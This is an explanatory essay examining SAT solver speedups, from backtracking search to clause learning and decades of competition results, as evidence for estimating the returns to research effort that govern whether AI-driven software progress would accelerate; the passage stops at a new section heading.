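# SAT solver speedups as evidence on the returns to software research

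## SAT solvers and the threshold for accelerating progress

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. This problem is called Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle open problems. Solvers have become much faster since the 1990s, and public contests have produced detailed results over that time, so SAT is one of the few areas of software with a long record of progress. Forecasters have used that record to study whether progress in AI software would speed up or fade if AI systems took over the work of improving it. In the simplest models, the answer depends on a single number, the returns to research effort. Only a handful of measurements of this number exist, and one comes from SAT solvers.

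### An easy formula and a hard problem

Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, introduce the problem with a formula of three variables and four clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and all four must be true. If x₁ is true, the clause (not x₁ or x₂) requires x₂ to be true. The clause with three "nots" then requires x₃ to be false. The other two clauses contain x₂, so they are already true, and the formula is satisfiable. Adding two more clauses, "not x₂" and "not x₃", would make it unsatisfiable, because together they contradict (x₂ or x₃). A solver must either find an assignment that satisfies the formula or prove that none exists. Practitioners call each formula they give to a solver an instance.

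Three variables allow eight assignments, few enough to try by hand. A hundred variables allow about 10^30, and formulas from industry can have tens of thousands of variables. Nobody has found a method that solves every SAT instance quickly, meaning in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the formula. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete, so such a method would also give a quick way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

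But that result concerns the worst case, and it puts no lower limit on the time needed for a formula that describes a real circuit. The usual explanation for solvers' success is that industrial instances contain a "hidden structure" that solvers exploit without anyone having spelled it out. Fichte and colleagues treat this as a partial explanation. Researchers have found structural features that correlate with solver speed, but a correlation doesn't guarantee that a solver will be fast on the next instance, and the firm guarantees apply mostly to other algorithms. Solvers still perform poorly on certain random and cryptographic formulas. Very large practical gains were therefore possible with no change in the theory, and any figure for those gains holds only for the instances chosen.

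The SAT problems that matter in practice come from hardware and software verification, planning, and tracking dependencies between software packages. Solvers have also been used in mathematics, where they settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about splitting the whole numbers into two groups. The proof was about 200 terabytes long, and only another program could check it.

### From backtracking to clause learning

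In the 1990s the solvers that could prove a formula unsatisfiable mostly used DPLL, a backtracking search named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what that choice forces, much as in the example above. When a clause comes out false, the solver undoes its latest choice and tries the opposite value. It keeps no record of why the branch failed, so it can run into the same conflict repeatedly in different parts of the search. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), introduced in a solver called GRASP, traces each conflict back to the choices responsible and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. If setting x₁ and x₇ to true leads to failure whatever the other variables do, the solver adds (not x₁ or not x₇) and can skip later branches that contain the pair. It can also jump back over several choices at once. A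 later solver, Chaff, made CDCL fast on large formulas with a data structure that reduced the work of backtracking and a rule for choosing variables that favoured those in recent conflicts. On formulas that checked the behaviour of circuits over a limited number of steps, CDCL ran up to a hundred times faster than any other approach.

Competitions spread the use of CDCL. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) counts three competitions in the 1990s and 17 from 2002 to 2025, plus six smaller events under other names. In 2002, only four of the 19 entrants used CDCL. After MiniSat, a short and readable open-source solver, beat all others in 2005, people began to build new solvers on top of the best existing code, and competition entries must now be open source.

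The 2025 main track ran 26 solvers on 400 instances, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The organisers rank solvers by average running time and count an unsolved instance as twice the limit. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" must also output a proof for a separate program to check, and a wrong answer disqualifies the solver. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 instances. SAtRes, a research group that competed at the July 2026 contest in Lisbon, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the winner of the same track solved 276. The lower score does not mean solvers got worse, because the organisers change the instances and sometimes the machines from year to year. For the same reason, comparing winning scores across years does not give a reliable rate of progress.

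### Why Grace studied algorithms

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put SAT first among the areas she examined. She studied how quickly and smoothly existing algorithms improve, and whether the gains shrink as a field matures, because she expected that the most intelligent minds would one day be software. Their intelligence could then improve as quickly as the underlying algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, wrote in *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* that the report was meant to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", roughly the study of what a mind gains by investing in its own improvement. MIRI defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware.

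Grace wrote that, ideally, one would know how much improvement comes from a year of an intelligent person's time. But inputs are harder to measure than outputs. Even when a program belongs to one person, it is unclear how many hours that person spends on it and how many of the ideas come from a wider community. Most of her data therefore describe outputs. For SAT she had solving times but no data series on research effort, so estimating returns from her report also requires data on effort and a model that connects effort to solving times.

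### The Jones law of motion

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, including SAT solvers:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the proportion by which A rises per unit of time. The symbols have these meanings:

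- **A** is software efficiency. If a new version needs half the computation of an old one for the same result, A has doubled.
- **I** is research input, such as the number of people publishing in the field.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how strongly the current growth rate responds to more input at the same moment. With λ = 1, twice the researchers give twice the growth rate. With λ = 0.5 it takes four times the researchers.
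- **β** (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as A rises. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same law. He calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and he therefore caps it at 1. Erdil and colleagues allow λ to exceed 1.

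If research input I stays constant and β is positive, the growth rate of efficiency A falls as A rises. To keep that growth rate steady, input has to grow just fast enough for I^λ to offset A^(−β), which happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input is then λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, and efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of input. In a field with r = 2 where research input grows by 5% a year, efficiency eventually grows by about 10% a year.

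None of this involves acceleration yet. Progress in a field staffed by people can slow even when r is well above 1, if nobody new joins the field.

### The threshold at r = 1

If the software itself does the research, making it more efficient also increases research input. If an AI system is as good at research as a human expert and runs on a fixed stock of hardware, halving the computation it needs lets the same hardware run twice as many copies, which doubles research input. Research input is then I = cA, where A is the software's efficiency and the constant c reflects the amount of hardware. Solver speed is a natural comparison because it also measures how much computation a program needs when it runs. Grace had already suggested that, to predict self-improvement, one should probably measure output in the same way as input.

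Putting cA in place of I gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. For positive β, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which presents the results of Erdil and colleagues for a wider audience, borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" for the outcomes above and below this threshold. It also warns that the equation treats thinking as the only input, although research also uses computation for experiments.

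How sharp is the difference? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out the time that each doubling takes. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes (1/2)^(λ−β) times as long. Take λ = 1 and let the first doubling last one year:

| Years needed for | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
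|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd doubling | 0.71 | 2 |
| 3rd doubling | 0.50 | 4 |
| 4th doubling | 0.35 | 8 |
| All of the first ten | 3.3 | 1,023 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little over three years with r = 2 and about a thousand years with r = 0.5. In the slower case, efficiency still rises every year, but always by the same absolute amount, so the percentage gain shrinks.

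The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 2 and β = 1, r is again 2, but each doubling takes half as long as the last instead of 0.71 times as long.

In the r = 2 column, the durations (1, 0.71, 0.50 and so on) never add up to more than about 3.4 years, so efficiency in the equation reaches infinity in less than three and a half years. Economists call this divergence in finite time. It is a property of the equation, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting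 Effective Physical Limits?* notes that progress could slow well before those limits.

Ord shows that accelerating growth need not diverge, meaning reach infinity in finite time. In the Jones law the two always occur together, but only because the law raises A to a fixed power. Under a slightly different equation, dA/dt = A·log(A), growth accelerates forever without diverging. He also shows that divergence requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. An r > 1 is therefore best read as implying a period of acceleration, whose length depends on how much room for improvement remains.

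### Who does the research on solvers

A faster SAT solver may shorten test runs a little, but it does not produce new heuristics or code. Doubling its speed therefore does not double the research input, so the step I = cA fails for SAT.

Solvers do contribute to a looser kind of feedback, since engineers use them to verify the chips on which later solvers run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes such feedback, which most technologies show in some form, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. SAT solving has never had self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers can try to estimate r from the field's history of human research effort and rising efficiency, but they then use the estimate to model a different kind of software, which would do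 its own research.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models rewrote solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. Over 70 rounds, one agent planned changes and another coded them, using results on the 2024 instances as feedback. The three best solvers they produced were then tested on the 2025 instances, which had not been used in development. They solved 347, 345 and 344, while that year's official winner solved 334 on the same machines. Language models also contributed to the official winner, according to Nadel's survey talk *SAT Solving* (2026). The 2026 competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, according to the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

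Software now does part of the research on solvers, but this research does not yet improve the software doing it. After 70 rounds, the Claude models were no cheaper to run and no better at programming than before, because they had improved a solver. Epoch AI estimated r using solver data from a 2020 study, which predates this use of AI models and measures research input by counting publishing authors.

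## How much faster SAT solvers have become

Estimating r for SAT solvers requires knowing how fast their efficiency has grown. Researchers have measured this both by comparing the best times on formulas that appeared in more than one contest and by running old solvers beside new ones. The rates they found depend heavily on which formulas they used and how they averaged the results.

### Contest timings from 2007 to 2011

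Grace used the published results of the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions, which contain 190,074 timings on 3,015 instances. Few instances appeared in more than one contest, but she found 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted instance was reused in the next contest and solved by at least one entrant. For each case, she compared the fastest time in the first contest with the fastest time in the second. Hardware changes had little effect on this comparison, because the organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, and the 2011 processors were newer and had more memory but a lower clock speed.

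Solving times in the first contest spanned about six orders of magnitude, so any comparison of total time would have depended on a few very slow instances. Grace instead divided each instance's later time by its earlier time and averaged the ratios, which gives every instance equal weight. The average ratio over two years was 0.65, equivalent to a fall of 19% a year. The individual ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, though a few instances took two to ten times longer than before.

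Contests also include random instances, which the organisers generate afresh each time from the same distributions, so Grace could only compare one batch with the next. About half of each batch is satisfiable, and satisfiable instances take very different times to solve from unsatisfiable ones, so the median fluctuates. She used the 25th and 75th percentiles of the solving times instead. The table gives her annual falls in solving time, and the last column shows how long efficiency would take to double at the combined rate.

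| Instances | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% | about 3 years |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% | about 5.5 years |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% | about 2 years |

Solvers improved faster in the second period on every measure, and Grace thought the change in hardware was too small to explain the difference. But the 36% figure is based on only 51 instances, compared with 138 for the earlier period.

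Her report's summary gives a lower range of 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Two of the three combined rates in her tables are above that range. The gap matters because efficiency takes more than 13 years to double at 5% a year. The rates in the tables are better to use because they come directly from the timings.

Even the tables probably understate progress. One reason, as Grace points out, is that solving times depend partly on luck, and her method gives too much weight to instances that someone happened to solve quickly the first time. Suppose two instances typically take 100 seconds each, but took 10 and 1,000 seconds in the first contest. If both take 100 seconds in the second contest, the ratios of new to old times are 10 and 0.1, which average about 5. Solvers would appear to have become five times slower even though they hadn't changed.

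Her average also barely reflects very large gains. If one instance takes as long as before and another is solved a thousand times faster, the mean ratio of new to old solving time is about 0.5, the same as if the second were solved a million times faster. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, suits a growth rate better. For ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.37. And Grace excluded timeouts from her averages, so an instance that no 2007 solver could finish adds nothing to the measured gain, however quickly a 2009 solver finished it.

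On the other hand, the gains may be overstated, because the organisers publish the instances and developers can tune their solvers to formulas that are later reused. They can't do this with random instances, and Grace took the larger gains on those as a sign that tuning had little effect. That argument holds at the 75th percentile, where times on random instances fell by 29% a year, but not at the 25th, where they fell by only 12%.

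Solving times fell faster for harder instances. Among industrial and handcrafted instances, they fell by 9% a year for those that first took less than a second, by 14% for those that took between one and 100 seconds, and by 24% for those that took more than 100 seconds. Random instances showed the same pattern at the 25th percentile but not at the 75th. Grace reasoned that progress on any one problem should therefore slow down as the problem becomes easier. Luck may account for part of the pattern, because an instance that took unusually long once will tend to be solved faster the next time.

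### Hand-picked instances

Grace also reproduced times collected by João Marques-Silva, one of the two creators of GRASP, the first CDCL solver. He had chosen his instances to illustrate how quickly solvers had improved. These are four of the seven, with times in seconds:

| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
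| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

The first row shows a speedup of about 180,000 times in seven years, or a doubling every five months. The last row shows no measurable progress. Anyone who picks the instances after seeing the results can get almost any rate of progress between these two.

Marques-Silva's hardware is also unclear, so faster machines may have contributed to the speedup. The times are uncertain too. In a second set of his records, the 1994 time for bf1355-638 is 311 seconds instead of 1,805. That set includes later solvers, and the gains shrink over time. On one instance, design_1, the 1994 solver took more than 1,800 seconds, GRASP took 35 seconds, the 2003 version of MiniSat took 0.11 seconds, and PicoSAT, from 2008, took 0.68 seconds.

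Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast. She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, and instances chosen early more than those chosen after some progress. Hand-picked records can still show how fast progress gets at its best, but they are a poor guide to the average rate, which is what the Jones law requires. Competition instances also involve some selection, since organisers may keep the ones they expect to remain at a useful level of difficulty.

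### The Time Leap Challenge

Grace's report covered six areas, including chess, factoring and physics simulation. Across them, she concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. Her SAT data provide little evidence about the hardware gains, because the machines barely changed between contests.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2021), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured both halves. They gathered old computers from friends and colleagues and old solvers from archives, and then ran new solvers on a 1999 computer and old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances. These are the numbers solved:

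| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Solved by at least one of these | 53 | 134 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| Solved by at least one of these | 124 | 198 |

On the old computer, an old solver solved 41 instances on average. The average rose to 91 for old solvers on the new computer and to 92 for new solvers on the old computer, so hardware and software progress look about equal, with software very slightly ahead. Hardware is ahead if we count the instances solved by at least one solver in each group. By that count, the old solvers on the new computer solved 134 instances, and the new solvers on the old computer solved 124.

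These counts don't measure how much faster solving became, because a formula solved in one second counts as much as one solved in 899. The newer computer's clock speed was 5.6 times the older one's (2.6 gigahertz against 467 megahertz), yet Glucose solved only 1.8 times as many instances on it. The near-tie is more informative, because it suggests that better software helped about as much as better hardware on these formulas. The solvers are only 13 to 16 years apart, while the computers are 20 years apart, so equal totals would mean that software improved faster per year. Erdil and colleagues later inferred from this experiment that solver efficiency doubles about every two years.

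Several choices behind the tie helped the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues tested candidate sets of instances with Glucose, one of the new solvers, and chose a set of which it solved 189 out of 200. Developers had already used that set widely for tuning. They also left out recent contest instances that were too large for the old computer, where the new solvers had to run. To make the results reproducible, they held the 2019 processor at its base frequency, which slowed the old solvers somewhat.

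The comparison's starting date greatly helped the old solvers. SATO, which dates from 2000 and is closer in age to the 1999 computer, solved 19 instances on the 2019 machine, while Forklift, from 2003, solved 105. Software would clearly have won a comparison that began with solvers as old as the computer, because it would have included the switch to CDCL.

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called the first version of the experiment, published in 2020, "bogus" because it ignored wrong answers by old solvers. They argued that correcting such errors would make the new solvers look much better. In one case, a version of Chaff had reported "satisfiable" within a tenth of a second on an unsatisfiable formula. The 2021 version, which supplied the counts above, checks the answers and drops the solvers with many errors. The critics' other objection, that 200 instances from one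 uncommon set are a narrow basis, still applies.

The 2021 paper found no clear winner between algorithms and hardware, and concluded that better algorithms were at least as important as better hardware. In their later survey of the field, Fichte and colleagues wrote that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

### Software and hardware gains multiply

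The same experiment included three solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote for his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth built them in a uniform style and without hardware tricks, so they differ mainly in method. His plain DPLL solver, which backtracks without learning from conflicts, solved 6 instances on both the 1999 computer and the 2019 one. A variant that looks ahead before committing to a choice solved 16 on the older computer and 19 on the newer one. His CDCL solver went from 30 to 98, or from 36 to 111 when a program simplified the formulas beforehand.

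Twenty years of hardware progress did not measurably improve the results of plain DPLL, probably because its search grows exponentially on most of these formulas. If each extra variable doubles the running time, a computer that is 32 times faster can handle only five more variables. Clause learning shortens the search enough that a faster machine can solve many more formulas.

Replacing DPLL with CDCL added 24 solved instances on the 1999 computer and 92 on the new one, so the total gain can't be divided into a software share and a hardware share. MapleSat19 won the 2019 contest but did worst of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that data structures designed for large caches might be one of the causes. The Jones law describes efficiency with a single number, A, but for SAT solvers A depends on the computer as well as on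 the formulas.

### Past winners on one cluster

Karem Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who created GRASP together, had both argued that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues tested this claim with a larger comparison. They collected nearly every competition winner since 1992, along with GRASP and Chaff, and updated the old code to work with modern compilers. They then ran all the solvers on six sets of contest formulas from 2002 to 2022, using the same processors from 2016 and allowing up to 5,000 seconds per formula.

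Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, added further sets, including 5,355 instances from a special anniversary track. The table shows how many instances some of the solvers solved:

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Limmat (2002) | 23 | 80 | 49 | 1,409 |
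| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 74 | 203 | 205 | 3,470 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 281 | 3,930 |

Newer solvers do better on every set, including the old ones, so the gains can't be explained only by recent contests choosing formulas that suit recent solvers. Biere and colleagues describe mostly slow yearly gains, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. A later one came between 2016 and 2020, depending on the set, and was due in large part to more aggressive simplification and to local search, which tries to repair a complete assignment by changing a few values at a time.

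Biere and colleagues name two weaknesses of their study. All of them organise or enter the competition, so a finding of steady progress serves their interests. Developers also test new ideas on formulas from past competitions, which may make each new solver look better on those formulas than it would on new ones.

Biere and colleagues' results allow a rough check on the second problem. The 2022 winner was built on the 2021 winner, and its developers had access to the 2021 formulas. It solved 290 of those, against 284 for its predecessor. On the 2022 formulas, which were new to both solvers, it solved 281 and its predecessor 284. But on the 2023 formulas, also new to both, it was ahead again, by 232 to 223. Tuning may account for some of the small differences between successive winners, but it can't plausibly explain a rise from 49 to 281 formulas solved over twenty years.

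Entrants also supply many of the formulas. According to Codel and colleagues, 184 of the 400 instances in the 2025 main track were new submissions. The 2023 contest shows how much this can affect the results. The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, adds variables to a formula when doing so reduces the number of clauses. It solved 285 of the 2023 instances, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 instances, however, it solved 272, fewer than the 2022 winner's 281. Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams had submitted formulas suited to this kind of technique. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL, which lacks the technique, solved 256 of the 2023 instances, more than the winners of 2020, 2021 or 2022 did.

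Outside the contests, the gains can disappear. Solvers often work inside larger programs, which send them long series of related formulas. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who compared the winners from 2016 to 2020 with the much older MiniSat on optimisation problems that produce such series. The winners did better than MiniSat on only two families of problems. Another study found that newer solvers did beat MiniSat on formulas from program verification, but it ranked the solvers differently from the competition.

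### Whether the gains are slowing

On the anniversary set, the number of solved instances rose by 1,618 between the 2002 and 2008 winners, by 443 between 2008 and 2014, and by 416 between 2014 and 2020. Part of that slowdown is built into the measure, because a solver that already handles most of a set has less left to gain. The share of remaining instances that newer solvers managed to solve is a fairer guide:

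| Period | 2002 set | 2011 set | 2022 set | Anniversary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2008 | 57% | 51% | 40% | 41% |
| 2008–2014 | 21% | 9% | 7% | 19% |
| 2014–2020 | 23% | 40% | 36% | 22% |

Progress was fastest in the first period on all four sets. It then slowed but did not keep falling, and on two sets it recovered strongly. Since the remaining instances are presumably harder, solving an equal share of them could reflect a larger gain in speed. Tuning has the opposite effect, because developers of later solvers had seen many of these formulas. The counts therefore show rapid progress in the years after CDCL arrived and no clear trend since 2008.

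Contest scores can't extend the series to the present, because the instances and machines change between contests. In 2025, for example, the organisers moved the main track to a new cluster with 30 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, and some runs crashed on very large formulas.

The runs on a common cluster stop at the 2023 winner, except for a newer version of Kissat that Biere and colleagues tested in 2024. That version solved 301 of the 2022 instances, up from a previous best of 284, and 290 of the 2023 instances, up from 285. Solvers were evidently still improving, although both sets of instances were already public when they tested it.

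## From solver speed to an estimate of returns

Erdil and colleagues combined a growth rate for solver efficiency with one for research input and estimated a median r of 3.54, with a 90% interval from 1.28 to 6.90. This is the highest of their estimates for five software fields, and the only one whose interval lies entirely above the threshold of 1. It is poorly supported because nobody measured the efficiency growth used to calculate it.

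### Where the two growth rates come from

Erdil and colleagues assumed that solver efficiency doubled every two years from 1997 to 2018, about the rate that Moore's law gives for hardware. They based this on the abstract of the Time Leap Challenge, where Fichte and colleagues write that progress in algorithms had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware. At that rate, efficiency grew about 1,450 times over the 21 years. Erdil and colleagues describe the figure as a coarse average, since solvers improved faster on some instances and much more slowly on others.

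For research input, they counted how many different people wrote papers that OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, lists under the concept "boolean satisfiability problem". Their naive estimate of r, 4.17, is the growth rate of solver speed divided by the growth rate of this count. A doubling of speed every two years is growth of 34.7% a year, compounded continuously. Dividing that by 4.17 implies that the number of authors grew 8.3% a year, so it doubled about every 8.3 years and rose nearly sixfold over the period.

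### Updating on a single data point

The Jones law has three unknown constants (θ, λ and β), and allowing for random variation adds a fourth. Standard statistical methods therefore need at least four observations of efficiency, and preferably many more. The only data point for SAT solvers was the average growth rate of efficiency over two decades.

Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference instead. They began with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the constants before considering the data. They also added random fluctuations to the Jones law, so that each combination of constants gives some probability of the observed growth in efficiency, given the author counts. Updating on the data then gives more weight to the combinations that make this growth likely.

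The priors were deliberately wide. λ and β each had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. Since r is their ratio, its prior median was also 1, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. After the update, the range for r narrowed to 1.28–6.90.

One observation can rule out so much partly because the priors for the other constants were less neutral. Erdil and colleagues chose them so that, in the typical case, efficiency and research input both grow exponentially and the ratio of their growth rates is r. The naive estimate is exact under that condition, so the Bayesian median for SAT is, unsurprisingly, fairly close to it. They warn that this choice of priors has a significant effect when there is only one data point.

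The interval also depends on the assumption that efficiency doubled every two years. It covers uncertainty about the constants and about random variation in progress, but not about that growth rate. We also can't test how well the model fits, because there is only one observation and so nothing to compare its predictions with.

Epoch AI's blog post on the results reports that the medians for SAT and three other fields exceed 1, but calls none of these findings statistically significant. That is correct for the other three fields, but the paper's interval for SAT excludes 1. The blog post's caution about SAT still seems sensible because of the quality of the data, even though the interval itself looks decisive.

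### Other rates of solver progress

The table below shows how r, calculated with the naive method, changes with the assumed doubling time when growth in authors is kept at 8.3% a year. These values are illustrations, not new estimates.

| Source of the efficiency growth | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as in Erdil and colleagues | 2 years | 4.2 |
| Grace, random instances, 75th percentile (29% a year) | 2.0 years | 4.1 |
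| Grace, industrial and handcrafted instances (19% a year) | 3.3 years | 2.5 |
| Grace, random instances, 25th percentile (12% a year) | 5.4 years | 1.5 |
| Clock speeds in the Time Leap Challenge | 6.1 years | 1.4 |

Grace's yearly falls in solving time cover only 2007 to 2011, while the growth in the number of authors is an average over 1997 to 2018, so the periods match only loosely. Still, all her measured rates give an r above 1. r drops to 1 only if efficiency doubles every 8.3 years, meaning solving times fall by 8% a year. That rate is within the 5–15% range in Grace's summary but below all the combined rates in her tables.

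The last row checks the step from the Time Leap Challenge to Moore's law. Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip, and manufacturers have used many of the extra components to add processor cores. Fichte and colleagues tested only sequential solvers, which can't spread their work over several cores, so the relevant hardware gain is the increase in single-core speed. They did not measure this gain, but the clock speeds differ by a factor of 5.6.

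If software brought a gain of the same size, efficiency would have doubled every six years, since the old and new solvers are about 15 years apart on average. That rate is surely too slow, because a 2019 core also does more work in each clock cycle and has larger caches. If, for illustration, it did four times as much work per cycle, r would be 2.5. A two-year doubling over 15 years would require the newer core to be about 180 times as fast, and so to do more than 30 times as much work per cycle, which seems far too much for one core.

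Other features of the experiment suggest faster software progress. The result, "at least as much", is a minimum. The main comparison also leaves out the gains from the switch to CDCL, which fall largely within the period Erdil and colleagues chose. The 2020 version they used also ignored wrong answers by old solvers. A doubling time of two years is therefore possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, and three or four years would fit the evidence at least as well.

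### Authors as a measure of effort

The author count is also flawed. It can include anyone who publishes on satisfiability, even theorists and people who only apply solvers, while a much smaller group writes the code that wins competitions. Someone who co-wrote one paper counts as much as someone who worked on solvers full time.

A count that is too broad does not bias r if solver developers remain a constant share of it, since r depends only on growth rates. If applications attracted people faster than solver engineering did, the count overstates the growth in relevant effort and r should be higher. The competition had 19 entrants in 2002 and 26 solvers in its main track in 2025, a rise of 1.4% a year. Using this very narrow measure as the research input would give an r of about 25, which is hard to believe.

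Solvers also benefit from ideas in neighbouring fields, but the count excludes the people who produced them. Chan and colleagues point out that such omissions can bias r in either direction, depending on whether the neighbouring fields grew faster or more slowly than the field itself.

Suppose instead that the two-year doubling is correct. Then r is 1 only if the true research input also doubled every two years, a 1,450-fold increase between 1997 and 2018. The number of people working on solvers cannot have grown that much. Computing power is also a research input, because developers test ideas by running solvers on large collections of formulas, and it might have grown by closer to that amount.

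In a made-up example, the computing power used for experiments doubles every two years, and computing and researchers each have a weight of one half in research input. Combined input then grows by 21.5% a year, and r is 1.6. But a software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of hardware, so only the researchers' half of the input could grow. The figure to compare with the threshold of 1 is therefore half of r, or 0.8. It falls below the threshold once computing has a weight of more than about 43%.

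Nobody knows the right weight for SAT. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists how AI companies divide research spending among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates for AI may be too high, because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly and may credit software with gains that depended on that growth.

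Erdil and colleagues propose that, as a minimum test of any measure of effort, the data should allow one to reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that effort has no influence on progress. Their own attempt with productivity data for the whole US economy failed this test despite having annual figures from 1948 to 2014, and the test can't be run at all for SAT solvers.

### More than quadruple the pace

The update also produced medians of 2.14 for λ and 0.65 for β. A λ of 2.14 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 4.4. This is hard to reconcile with a 2020 meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues, in which Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers.

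Other models assume much lower values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, following work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4. Both values fall within the 90% interval for SAT of 0.39 to 11.3, which is wide enough to be compatible with almost any belief about how well solver research can be parallelised.

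Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data. They hope that the ratio r can still be estimated when λ and β can't. A good argument for this is that when efficiency and input both grow at constant rates, many pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit equally well. Tadepalli adds that A has no natural unit, so historical growth rates can only identify ratios of this kind. In the US productivity data, input and output moved together so closely that 67 annual figures were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

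If r is 3.54, for example, a λ of 0.75 corresponds to a β of 0.21. Both this pair and the medians from the SAT estimate imply that efficiency growth would accelerate after full automation, but at very different rates. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% as long as the one before with the medians, and 69% as long with the lower pair.

However, the argument depends on steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show that the naive ratio also works outside steady growth if input keeps rising and λ is large, but can be badly wrong when λ is small. So if the high value of λ for SAT is unrealistic, there is less reason to trust either the naive estimate or a Bayesian median that stays close to it.

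### Stockfish and the other fields

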